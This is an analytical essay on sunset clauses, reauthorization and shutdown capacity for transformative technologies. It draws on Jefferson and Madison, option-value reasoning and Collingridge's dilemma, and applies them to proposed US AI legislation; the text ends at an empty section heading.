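# Sunset clauses and periodic reauthorization for transformative technologies

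## What a sunset clause does when nobody acts

A sunset clause ends a law, a licence or a power on a set date unless someone with the authority to renew it does so. Periodic reauthorization means repeating the renewal decision at fixed intervals. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, traces sunset clauses through American history: by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had standing committees that reported on temporary laws due for renewal, and the U.S. Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time.

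A transformative technology is one powerful enough to change how an economy or a society works, as nuclear power or advanced artificial intelligence might. A government that permits one can seldom foresee its effects, but it has several ways to keep the permission revocable. It can issue licences for a limited term, or divide a project into stages with approval gates, so that each new stage needs a new approval. A legislature can bind itself to vote on renewal by a certain date. All of these depend on the practical ability to switch the technology off.

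### The basic terms

An authorization is a public decision, by law or by licence, that lets someone build or use a technology or exercise a power. In March 2015, Palm Beach County, Florida, authorized the ride-hailing company Uber to operate without paying the county's fees or following its vehicle-for-hire rules. The authorization had a sunset clause, an end date after which it would expire, set for the end of September. Reauthorization is a new decision that keeps an authorization in force past its end date. In August 2015, Portland, Oregon, reauthorized Uber and its rival Lyft by extending a planned four-month pilot scheme. *Innovation Experimentalism* (Ranchordás, 2015), a study of how regulators can handle new technology under uncertainty, describes both cases.

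An authorization lapses if it reaches its end date without being renewed. Prohibitions can lapse too. Congress let the federal ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004, ten years after enacting it, by not passing a bill to make it permanent. Revocation ends an authorization before its term runs out and requires a decision to do so, as when a state takes away a driver's licence. An authorization's overseers are the people who decide whether it continues, including legislators, regulators, judges and, indirectly, voters.

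A review clause requires officials to re-examine an authorization or rule but, unlike a sunset clause, leaves it in force if they then do nothing. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends such reviews as the minimum for AI law where a sunset clause isn't feasible. He cites mixed evidence on their effects. Between 2001 and 2006, nine U.S. federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations, and very few changes followed. A later study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time.

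American states often combine review and expiry. The Mercatus Center (2015) describes typical terms of four to twelve years, with a review by legislative staff or state auditors, who recommend letting the law or board expire, changing it or leaving it alone. The review informs legislators, who must act before the end date if they want to keep the law or board.

### The same votes, opposite outcomes

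As Gersen puts it, temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. A permanent permission continues, while one with a sunset clause ends. The default matters because it determines whether supporters need the votes to renew the permission or opponents need the votes to repeal it.

Suppose a law permits some technology, and two chambers and a president must all agree to pass any bill. One chamber has turned against the technology by 55 votes to 45. The other chamber and the president still favour it.

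Suppose the first chamber of a legislature opposes a permission 55 to 45, while the second chamber supports it and the president would sign a renewal. If the law has no end date, the permission survives, because the opponents' repeal bill passes the first chamber but fails in the second. If the law has a sunset clause, the permission lapses, because the supporters' renewal bill fails in the first chamber.

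The example generalises. Count how many of the three actors favour the technology (and leave aside the power of a large majority in both chambers to override a president's veto):

| Actors in favour | Permanent permission | Permission with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Continues | Continues |
| Two | Continues | Lapses |
| One | Continues | Lapses |
| None | Ends by repeal | Lapses |

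Three actors who can each be for or against a technology make eight combinations. In the six where they disagree, the default alone determines the outcome. A sunset clause therefore gives each actor a veto over the technology's future, which a chamber can use as easily against a technology that does more good than harm as against a dangerous one.

When the First Congress debated the Impost Act, an early tariff law, some members thought a sunset clause was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the statute. Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison had predicted at the Constitutional Convention that legislators would limit the duration of doubtful laws "so as to require renewal instead of repeal". He proposed the clause, and Congress adopted it.

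The default also determines who has to do the work. Opponents of a permanent law must build a coalition to repeal it, while supporters of an expiring law must build one to save it, and Gersen thinks it almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law. Whether temporary laws cost legislators more effort in total is much less clear. Say that a temporary law costs *a* to enact and *b* to re-enact after *k* years, that the permanent version costs *c*, and that legislators discount each year of delay by a factor *δ*. Ignoring the effort that both sides spend between votes, the temporary law is cheaper when

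*a* + *δ*ᵏ*b* < *c*.

If *a* and *b* are 80, *c* is 100 and *δ* is 0.95 (invented numbers), a three-year term costs about 149 and a thirty-year term about 97, so short terms are probably expensive in this sense. But long terms lose much of the effect, since interested parties will treat a law with a distant end date as permanent and lobby accordingly.

The example leaves out the bargaining that real legislators do. A chamber that can refuse renewal can also demand changes in return for its consent. When the anti-terrorism powers of the USA PATRIOT Act came up for renewal in late 2005, Congress extended them for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006.

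Legislators also look at what would replace the expiring law. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and concludes that renewal depends less on the temporary policy than on whether certain key legislative actors can accept the permanent policy that would apply if it lapsed. The hostile chamber above can refuse to renew because a lapse would remove the permission, as its majority wants. If a lapse instead left the technology legal and unregulated, the same 55 members might well vote to renew.

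### Final dates, renewable dates and experiments

Some sunset clauses include no plan for renewal. Frazier calls these unqualified sunsets and thinks they suit emergencies such as pandemics, where legislators and the public may accept bold powers more readily if they know when those powers will end. Other clauses include a renewal procedure, so drafters must decide how long the first term lasts, what criteria legislators will use to judge the results, what majority renewal requires, and whether success leads to another term or permanence. The difference matters less for a statute, because a legislature can always pass the expired law again, than for a licence, which a regulator generally needs a legal basis to renew.

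Terminology varies between sources. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies clauses by what triggers expiry. Under this scheme, an unconditional clause is usually tied to a specific date, whether or not the law can be renewed. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), an experiment on public support for legislation, defines a conditional sunset as one that depends on an evaluation of the law.

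Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. Both set an expiry date in advance, which is why *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) examines them together as possible threats to legal certainty, but they differ in scope and purpose. A sunset clause can attach to a law that binds everyone, and is usually meant to remove rules that are no longer necessary. Ranchordás defines an experimental regulation as one that departs from existing law for a fixed period, applies only to a limited group or territory chosen on objective criteria, and is subject to evaluation. Every experimental regulation should therefore contain a sunset clause, but other laws can have one too.

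In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordás (2021) illustrates the idea with speed limits. For a set period, drivers on certain highways are allowed to exceed the limit by 20 km/h at weekends. Officials then compare traffic flow and air quality there with those on roads that kept the ordinary limit.

Whether a temporary rule is run as an experiment or simply given an end date can matter in court. In 1975 a U.S. appeals court considered a Federal Power Commission programme of advance payments in the gas industry, which the commission had run as an experiment and repeatedly extended. The judges found that the commission had not meaningfully reviewed its own results and sent the case back for more evidence. A bare end date gives a court much less basis for such a ruling. But an experiment needs people whom the new rule does not affect, for comparison, and a technology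 that spreads everywhere at once leaves few of them. Permission for such a technology can therefore expire on schedule without its overseers having learned much.

### Letting a licence lapse and taking it away

A licence holder ends up in the same position whether the licence lapses or the state revokes it, but American courts treat the two cases very differently.

The leading case on early withdrawal is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Burson* (1971). A Georgia clergyman drove between three rural communities for his work. A girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 in damages. Because he had no insurance, Georgia told him to deposit that amount as security or lose his licence and registration, and it refused to hear evidence that the accident was not his fault. The Court ruled against the state. It reasoned that once a state has issued a licence, the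 holder may come to depend on it for a living, and the state must offer a suitable hearing before taking it away, except in an emergency. But the Court also noted that Georgia could lawfully have denied licences to all uninsured drivers from the outset.

A second ruling, *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), concerned a term that had run out. A Wisconsin state university had hired David Roth for one year and declined to rehire him, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that he had no claim to the job beyond his contract, so the university did not owe him reasons or a hearing.

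Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply both rulings to a scheme under which developers would need government approval to train an AI model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or offer access to it online. They warn that open-ended licences would create an open-ended entitlement, and that a court might then require a hearing before the government could end a licence. If licences lapsed without timely renewal, the government would avoid that burden, because the regulator could wait for the expiry date instead of building a case against the company.

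The contrast has exceptions. Courts have let governments seize diseased food, and enemy property in wartime, before a full hearing, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow similar action against a model that poses an imminent danger. Some revocations don't need a prior hearing even in ordinary times. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), a truck driver relied on the Georgia ruling to challenge the revocation of his licence. He won in the lower court, but the U.S. Supreme Court found Illinois's procedures adequate and ruled against him.

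A lapse can still lead to lawsuits. Roth lost because he had not been promised a second year. Developers would presumably have a stronger claim under a statute that promised renewal to every developer who met listed conditions. Mark and Scher also leave open whether the government might owe compensation to a company that had invested heavily in a model it could no longer release. Some licensing laws also contain a continuation rule, which keeps an expired licence in force while a renewal application is pending.

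### What a real power to refuse requires

A legal right to refuse is of little use to overseers if they cannot accept the consequences of stopping. To be able to refuse in practice, they also need a default that ends the permission, independent information, and the means to enforce a stop.

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a statistical study of sunset legislation in American states. He reports that sunset laws are most effective when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice, and that the dates otherwise become symbolic. Even when a licence does lapse, nothing changes unless the underlying law forbids unlicensed use.

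Getting information is harder, because the licence holder usually has most of it. Ranchordás points out that regulators often struggle to learn from firms what risks their new products carry. A deadline alone does not solve that. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information. Gersen is more hopeful, since legislators who decide later can know more, but he concedes that they may give temporary laws little attention because the laws are temporary. Frazier suggests independent evaluators, such as the AI centres at American law schools, using criteria fixed in advance. That seems a sensible minimum, though to evaluate a frontier AI model or a reactor they would also need engineers and access to the system itself.

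The worked example is weakest in assuming that votes stay constant, because stopping a technology can become more disruptive over time. A society may come to depend on the technology during the term meant to test it, much as the Supreme Court noticed that a clergyman depended on his car. If hospitals and payment systems run on the technology by the time of the renewal vote, some of the 55 opponents may vote to renew the permission even if they still think granting it was a mistake.

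Enforcing a lapse depends on shutdown capacity, which is the technical, organisational and economic ability to stop using a technology once its authorization has ended. A lapse changes only the legal position, and people may not change their behaviour at once. *After the sunset*, a study of expired laws, argues that temporary legislation continues to affect what people do after its end date. Inspectors can see whether a nuclear reactor is running because it stands in one place, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies when its licence expires.

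## Two arguments for letting permissions expire: consent and learning

A sunset clause gives opponents of a technology a veto and makes its supporters win a new vote, so a legislature needs a reason to adopt one. Two arguments are common. The consent argument is that people who never agreed to a permission shouldn't have to assemble a majority to end it. The learning argument is that a government will know more about a technology after some years and should keep the power to act on that knowledge.

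### How Jefferson reached nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson set out the consent argument in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), written from France in the first summer of the French Revolution. He argued that one generation has no right to bind the next.

Jefferson started from the idea that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a thing and keep what it yields without owning it or using it up. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, says the idea was a cliché by Jefferson's day.

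Jefferson argued from there that a person's claim to land ends at death, and that heirs or creditors receive the land only because society's laws award it to them. So nobody has a natural right to commit land to paying his debts after he dies, since otherwise one man could spend several generations' income from it in advance. Jefferson held that a society's rights are just the sum of its members' rights, so a whole generation cannot bind its successors to its debts either. He applied the same limit to constitutions and laws, because government deals only with persons and property, which belong to the living.

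To turn the principle into a number, he imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. This generation could take on a debt for 34 years on its first day of adulthood, for 33 years a year later, and for one year at age 54. In reality, people come of age and die every day, so he proposed that a commitment should last until half of the adults alive when it began have died.

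Jefferson calculated the length of that period from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society where 23,994 people are born each year and die at the ages in the table. Its population would stay constant at 617,703, including 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Enforcing a law for longer, he wrote, "is an act of force and not of right".

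The calculation depends only on how long people live, so longer lives would lengthen the permitted term even for a technology that changes every year. The rule also falls short of its own ideal, because in Jefferson's imagined society 10,675 people turn 21 every year, and each of them may spend up to 19 years under laws they had no part in making. For a technology, then, the argument sets at most an upper limit on the term.

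Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can repeal what it dislikes and is therefore as free as if the law had expired. He replied that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he argued, the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and public councils are captured by factions and corrupted by bribery. The earlier example with two chambers and a president supports him, since a permanent permission there survives as long as one of the three favours it.

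He also applied the principle to commerce and invention. He thought no legislature could validly grant a perpetual monopoly, and he suggested that the coming American law on copyrights and inventions should give exclusive rights for 19 years instead of 14. In his view, people who had bought perpetual privileges had paid for something the seller had no right to sell, so compensating them would be generous but not obligatory. By the same reasoning, an investor in a permanently licensed technology would not be owed compensation if the licence ended after 19 years.

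### Madison's objections, and which of them apply to a licence

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790), Madison divided the acts of a society into constitutions, laws that contain irrevocable promises, and ordinary laws, and raised objections for each class.

Madison argued that a constitution that expired every 19 years would lose the respect that people give to old institutions, that its renewal would breed factions, and that a missed renewal would leave the country without a lawful government. The first and last of these worries concern constitutions. If a licence for one technology lapses, the legislature, the courts and all other laws remain in place, though a state that had come to run its tax system or its police on the technology would be a partial exception. The worry about factions does apply to licences, because a company and its opponents will both lobby harder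 as the renewal date approaches.

In his history of temporary laws, Gersen finds Madison's point about factions and instability open to challenge, but he thinks Madison was clearly right that it is hard to say where one generation ends and the next begins. Jefferson's rule doesn't require anyone to draw that line, though, because the 19 years run separately for each law, from the day it is made.

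In his objection about promises, Madison disputed the premise that the living receive the earth free of obligations. Nature gives them the earth only in its natural state, he wrote, and people who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe something in return. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, as when a nation borrows to repel an invasion whose evils would last for generations. He thought the American debt of his own day might have been incurred mainly for posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts.

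This objection does apply to a licence. If one generation builds a dam that supplies electricity to the next, the next generation has some duty to honour the terms on which the builders invested. The objection is therefore a reason to pay for past investment in a useful technology. But Madison added that the burdens passed on must not exceed the benefits. A technology that turns out to do more harm than good fails that test, so the objection gives no reason to keep it running.

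Madison argued that if all ordinary laws expired together, most property rights would disappear with them, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Jefferson had pointed to the obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal, and Madison replied that the same obstacles would make a necessary law hard to renew. A single lapsed licence would not bring anarchy, but a useful technology might lose its licence because of these obstacles. Madison also expected the possibility of a lapse to reduce the value of property beforehand, and the uncertainty to discourage steady industry. That worry applies fully to a single licence.

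Madison's last objection was that people can agree to existing laws tacitly, and that one may infer their agreement where nobody expressly dissents. Without tacit agreement, he argued, majority rule would collapse, because the rule that a majority may bind a minority itself rests on an agreement. Every person who came of age would have to accept that rule expressly before any vote could bind them.

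Tacit consent is a good defence of constitutions, because a society needs an accepted procedure before it can ask its members to agree to anything. It is a weaker defence of a permanent licence, because that procedure already exists and silence is poor evidence of agreement when a minority can block repeal. Although Madison rejected Jefferson's principle for some purposes, he said he would be glad to see it adopted as a curb on "imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens" on later generations.

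The consent argument, when applied to one technology, therefore withstands most of the objections in Madison's letter, except those about the duty to pay for benefits and the effect on investment. But it assumes that successors can shut the technology down, because otherwise they cannot withhold consent.

### What the option to stop is worth

Irreversible choices are also central to the learning argument, which economists first worked out for the natural environment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) took up the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain.

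Suppose a government must decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. If it preserves the valley, it can still build the reservoir after learning that the reservoir would be worth more, but once it floods the valley, it cannot get the valley back. Only preservation lets the government use what it learns, so preservation has a value beyond the valley's expected benefits. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or simply option value. In a reading list on environmental economics, the Maxwell School at Syracuse University summarises Arrow and Fisher's 1974 result that the irreversible conversion of a natural amenity to other uses should go more slowly when the amenity's future value is uncertain. Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, also from 1974, calls this the irreversibility effect.

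The same reasoning applies to a permission. Suppose a technology has a 0.7 probability of being benign and worth +10 in each of two periods, and a 0.3 probability of being harmful and worth −20 in each. Everyone learns which it is at the end of the first period. These figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

| Decision | Total if benign (0.7) | Total if harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
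|---|---|---|---|
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit permanently | +20 | −40 | 2 |
| Permit, and stop after one period if harmful | +20 | −20 | 8 |

If overseers always stop a harmful technology, the ability to stop is worth 6, which is the probability of harm (0.3) times the second-period loss avoided (20). Let *r* be the refusal probability, the chance that overseers refuse renewal when they should. The expiring permission is then worth 2 + 6*r*, of which the ability to stop contributes 6*r*. That contribution is 3 if overseers refuse half the time when they should, and zero if they never do. The refusal probability may fall from one renewal to the next if the technology changes the people who decide.

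The example overstates the value of sunset clauses in two ways. First, it assumes that a permission without an expiry date lasts forever, although a legislature might repeal it. If *q* is the chance that the legislature would repeal permission for a harmful technology at the same date, the clause adds only 6(*r* − *q*). Jefferson's claim about repeal therefore matters to the learning argument too, because the expiry date contributes more when repeal is harder.

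It also assumes that overseers never stop a benign technology. If they do so with probability *s*, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 × *s*, or 7*s*, and the option adds 6*r* − 7*s*. If overseers vote at random, they are as likely to refuse a benign technology as a harmful one, and the option has negative value. An expiry date therefore has value only if overseers can tell good technologies from bad ones better than chance.

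An expiry date can also justify a permission that would otherwise be a mistake. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.4, a permanent permission is worth −4, so a sensible government would refuse it. The same permission with a renewal date is worth −4 + 8*r*, which is positive if *r* is above one half. People who want a technology to go ahead may therefore have reason to favour a sunset clause, provided they trust the overseers to refuse renewal when necessary.

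Arrow and Fisher advised going slowly, and the original example shows when that is better than permitting a technology with an expiry date. Suppose laboratory research would reveal during the first period whether the technology is harmful, without anyone using it. A government that waits gains nothing in that period and then permits the technology only if it is benign, for an expected value of 7. An expiring permission is worth more than 7 only if *r* is above five sixths. So if research alone can show whether a technology is harmful, waiting is better unless overseers are very likely to refuse a harmful technology later. The case for permitting first is much stronger if people can learn about the effects only through use.

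### Gersen's case for deciding twice

Gersen applies the learning argument to legislation in general. He finds an early version in the *Federalist Papers*, where Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton expected the limit to force legislators to debate the army and vote on it "in the face of their constituents", and to give the opposition a regular occasion to alert the public.

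Gersen thinks a second decision can improve on the first in two ways besides drawing on later information. First, fear can fade in the meantime. People tend to overestimate new or vivid risks, and a temporary law lets politicians respond at once without committing the country for decades. The same reasoning presumably applies to early enthusiasm for a new technology. Second, lobbyists often know more than legislators and may hide what hurts their case. If lobbyists must return for a renewal, legislators can punish those who misled them. Venture capitalists similarly finance a young company in stages and keep the right to abandon it at each one.

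He favours expiry by default only for policies made under great uncertainty, such as responses to newly recognised risks. When the first decision is probably right, a second vote adds little information, takes effort and gives opponents a ready-made chance to end a good policy.

The learning argument depends on useful evidence arriving before the renewal date, but a trial period can produce misleading evidence. Gersen points out that people behave differently under a rule they expect to end. They may rush to collect a temporary benefit, which makes a weak policy look effective. They may also decline to make costly changes for a rule that may soon disappear, which makes a good policy look useless. Either response could lead legislators to make the wrong decision about renewal. A developer might likewise take unusual care until its licence has been renewed. Gersen therefore expects legislators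 to learn more from temporary laws when the evidence comes from outside sources such as scientific research than when it comes from the behaviour of the people the law affects.

The argument also depends on overseers acting on the evidence, which they sometimes don't. Congress extended a temporary tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. But renewal isn't automatic. Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992.

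*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives a more systematic reason for doubt. Its model implies that renewal depends on what legislators think of the underlying permanent policy, in which case the temporary law's results may not change many votes. The article even proposes predicting new members' votes on a renewal from their colleagues' past votes. Kysar, too, denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers more flexibility. In terms of the example, these are reasons to think that *r* is low even when the evidence is clear, though Gersen's own examples suggest that it varies a great deal from one law to another.

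### Collingridge's dilemma

In the worked example, the evidence and the power to act on it arrive together, at the end of the first period. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the two seldom coincide. His central claim is that while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that by the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling's 2018 review of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

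Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious and the changes very hard to make. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and fit it into social and economic life. Largely the same process therefore reveals the harm and makes it hard to undo.

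The dilemma affects *r*. Suppose overseers refuse to renew a harmful technology only if evidence of the harm has arrived and they are still able to stop it. If these two conditions are independent, *r* is the product of their probabilities. The figures below are also invented.

| Renewal date | Chance that evidence has arrived | Chance that overseers can still stop it | *r* | Gain from the option (6*r*) |
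|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.6 |

The middle date is best here, but it adds little more than a third of the 6 that a perfect option would. Moving the renewal date cannot remove the problem, because a later date improves one chance and worsens the other.

Some proposals for handling new technology make the trade-off worse. In *Innovation Experimentalism*, Ranchordás discusses sunrise clauses, which delay a rule until a later date and until certain conditions are met. She suggests holding back regulation of some innovations, such as driverless cars and social robots, until regulators know more or the technology is widely on the market. Regulators who wait that long will have better evidence, but on Collingridge's account they will also face an entrenched industry. Ranchordás partly allows for this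 by suggesting that regulators announce the safety rules for technologies that might be dangerous in advance, so that innovators can prepare.

Even the evidence available at a late renewal date can mislead. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners fear a shortage, assume that demand will grow and build more power stations. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, which appears to confirm the forecast. Overseers who look only at how much people use a technology could make the same mistake.

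### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to accept that they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake does little damage before they correct it.

He turned this into practical advice:

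- Keep several technical options alive, so that society doesn't rely on one.
- Prefer technologies with low control costs, meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. If nobody knows that cost, prefer low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the project has to stop.
- Prefer many small units to a few large ones, and short lead times to long ones.
- Go on monitoring and debating a technology after it has become established.

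He studied nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle as examples of inflexible technology. Such projects take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure.

Following this advice would raise the second chance in the table, that of being able to stop at the middle date. If a more flexible design raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, *r* would rise from 0.36 to 0.54 and the option would add 3.2 instead of 2.2. But Genus and Stirling note that small, flexible systems give up the economies of scale of large ones, and Collingridge himself wrote that flexibility is usually expensive. In the example, the added flexibility is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 1.

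Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that nobody could make this comparison in time. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it or the damage from failing to. A developer has to decide how much to spend on correctability, but has no basis for deciding if early prediction is impossible, as Collingridge assumes. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial, and a flexible approach might delay something urgent, such as a cure for AIDS.

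I find no such paralysis in Croy's own conclusion.

He argues that complete ignorance is rare, and that forecasters in 1990, for example, could say far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about petrol ones. When people can predict a little, he recommends developing a range of designs and making sure some are correctable. When they can already foresee serious dangers, he accepts that slow and correctable development is justified. That seems the better position, and the learning argument needs it, because calculating the 6 in 6*r* requires rough estimates of the chance and size of the harm.

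### The cost to investors

Madison's worry that uncertainty discourages industry is now the standard objection to short terms. A company that may lose its licence in three years has less reason to build a factory that takes ten years to pay for itself.

Gersen's formula for the value of a law to its beneficiaries shows how large the effect could be. If a permission yields the same benefit every year and *δ* is again the yearly discount factor, a term of *n* years without renewal is worth a fraction 1 − *δ*ⁿ of a permanent permission. With *δ* at 0.95, a three-year term is worth 14 percent of a permanent one, a ten-year term 40 percent and Jefferson's nineteen-year term 62 percent. A good chance of renewal reduces the loss. Customers and suppliers may also face costs. Ginsburg et al. list duplicative switching costs among the drawbacks of temporary law, since people who adapt to a rule may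 have to adapt again when it ends.

If *d* is the total expected loss from this deterrence, the expiry date adds 6*r* − *d*, so it is worth having only if *r* is greater than *d*/6. Suppose developers invest less, so that a benign technology yields 8 a period instead of 10, while a harmful one does as much damage as before. The expected loss over two periods is 0.7 × 2 × 2, or 2.8, so overseers must refuse a harmful technology at least 47 percent of the time for the clause to break even.

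The result changes if lower investment also limits the harm. If the whole project, including the damage, shrinks by a fifth, the expiring permission is worth 0.8 × (2 + 6*r*), and the clause breaks even when *r* is only about 8 percent. The objection is therefore stronger where a short permission period discourages spending on quality or safety than where it mainly slows expansion.

Some deterrence is also desirable, because a credible threat of refusal makes developers hesitate to invest in technology they suspect is harmful. Deterrence is wasteful when developers of benign technologies hold back for fear that overseers will refuse them by mistake. Clear renewal criteria would reduce mistaken refusals and let developers judge their chances.

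Patents show that people will invest under a right that ends on a known date. The comparison is imperfect, because an inventor can keep selling the product after the patent expires, while the holder of an expired licence has to stop.

A longer licence term reassures investors, but it also encourages the large, specialised investments that Collingridge thought made technologies hard to control. Lengthening the term may therefore lower both *d* and *r*. The conflict is milder for technologies with low fixed costs, because developers lose less if the licence lapses and overseers destroy less value by refusing to renew it.

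## What expires: the permission, the safeguard or the ban

The sunset clauses discussed so far end a permission to use a technology. Legislators also put end dates on safety rules and prohibitions, and letting these expire loosens control of the technology instead of tightening it. If a law requiring safety tests expires, the tests are no longer required and the technology stays legal.

In the earlier example, a hostile chamber could stop a technology by refusing to renew its permission. If the sunset clause applies to a testing requirement instead, a chamber that favours the technology could end the requirement by refusing to renew it.

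| What expires | Legal position after a lapse | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| A permission | Using the technology is illegal again | Opponents of the technology |
| A safeguard | The technology is legal, with fewer rules | Companies that found the rules costly |
| A ban | The technology is legal | People who want to use it |

Real cases are often less tidy, because a lapse can bring another law into play or leave people unsure what the law now requires.

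### Waivers that expire

Developers in the United States generally don't need a federal licence to build or release an AI model, so American AI bills contain few permissions that could expire. The nearest equivalent is a waiver, which exempts its holder from a rule. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let an AI company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that obstruct its product. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it a limited number of times.

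If officials fail to renew a waiver, the ordinary rule applies again, so deadlock benefits the people who support the rule. Their advantage may shrink as a company with a waiver gains customers, because the company can argue that ending the waiver would hurt those customers too.

Like the experimental regulations that Ranchordás describes, each waiver covers a limited group for a fixed period. But because companies would choose whether to apply, officials would struggle to tell whether good results came from relaxing the rule or from the kind of company that applied.

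### Three-year safeguards in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. It ran to 269 pages, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that most of its major provisions would expire after three years, including:

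- the legal basis and $100 million annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models;
- a duty on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model;
- a licensing system for the private auditors who would check those developers;
- the preemption of state laws on AI development, meaning that federal law would override them.

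The first three are safeguards, and letting them expire would free developers from federal oversight. Preemption bans state safeguards, so letting it expire would allow states to regulate developers again. If Congress deadlocked over the whole package, the law would return to roughly what it was before the Act, with few federal duties and the states free to impose their own.

That outcome would benefit states that want strict rules, and developers might like it less than renewal. Each side would have something to lose, which improves the chance of a deal. The arrangement would work much less well if the dates differed. If preemption were permanent and the audits expired, for example, developers could wait for the audits to end.

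A three-year term would also produce little evidence. The draft gives the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. Twice-yearly audits would begin a year after enactment, so Congress would have about four reports on each developer by the end of the term. A lapse would remove the centre's legal basis along with the rules, when Congress would need someone to measure the effects of losing those rules.

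Cato usually distrusts regulation, yet it objects that the draft's large system of governance would unwind after a short period and depend on "volatile political winds". It worries that the government will intervene anyway, without settled rules. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all customers to comply. If a lapse of the rules led to more such orders, developers would gain much less from deadlock than the table suggests.

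### A testing programme that ends before its ban

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 4(a) requires developers of these systems to take part and to provide code, training data and model weights on request. Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy such a system without complying with section 4(a) and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Section 5(d) ends the programme after seven years "unless renewed by Congress".

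The bill's end date covers only the programme, not the deployment ban, and the bill has no rule for what should happen to the ban after the programme ends.

On one reading, every developer complies automatically and may deploy its systems, because it cannot breach a duty to join a programme that no longer exists. On another, the law forbids every new deployment above the threshold, because nobody can comply without taking part in the programme.

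A court would probably choose the first reading. Developers need to supply only the information "necessary to carry out the program", and without a programme no information is necessary. Courts are also generally reluctant to punish people for failing to do something impossible. Deadlock would benefit developers under the first reading and opponents of advanced AI under the second. One sentence in the bill could settle the question, either by ending the ban when the programme ends or by forbidding new deployments until Congress acts.

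The sponsors seem to have meant the programme as a step towards permanent rules. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, which could include licensing, and then update the recommendation every year. Congress would have a plan and at least five updates before the seven years ran out, far more than under the June 2026 draft.

In its 2025 paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, welcomes this planning requirement but points out that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. The evidence for a renewal vote could therefore miss dangers that arise before release.

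### Safeguards that Congress or an agency can lose by inaction

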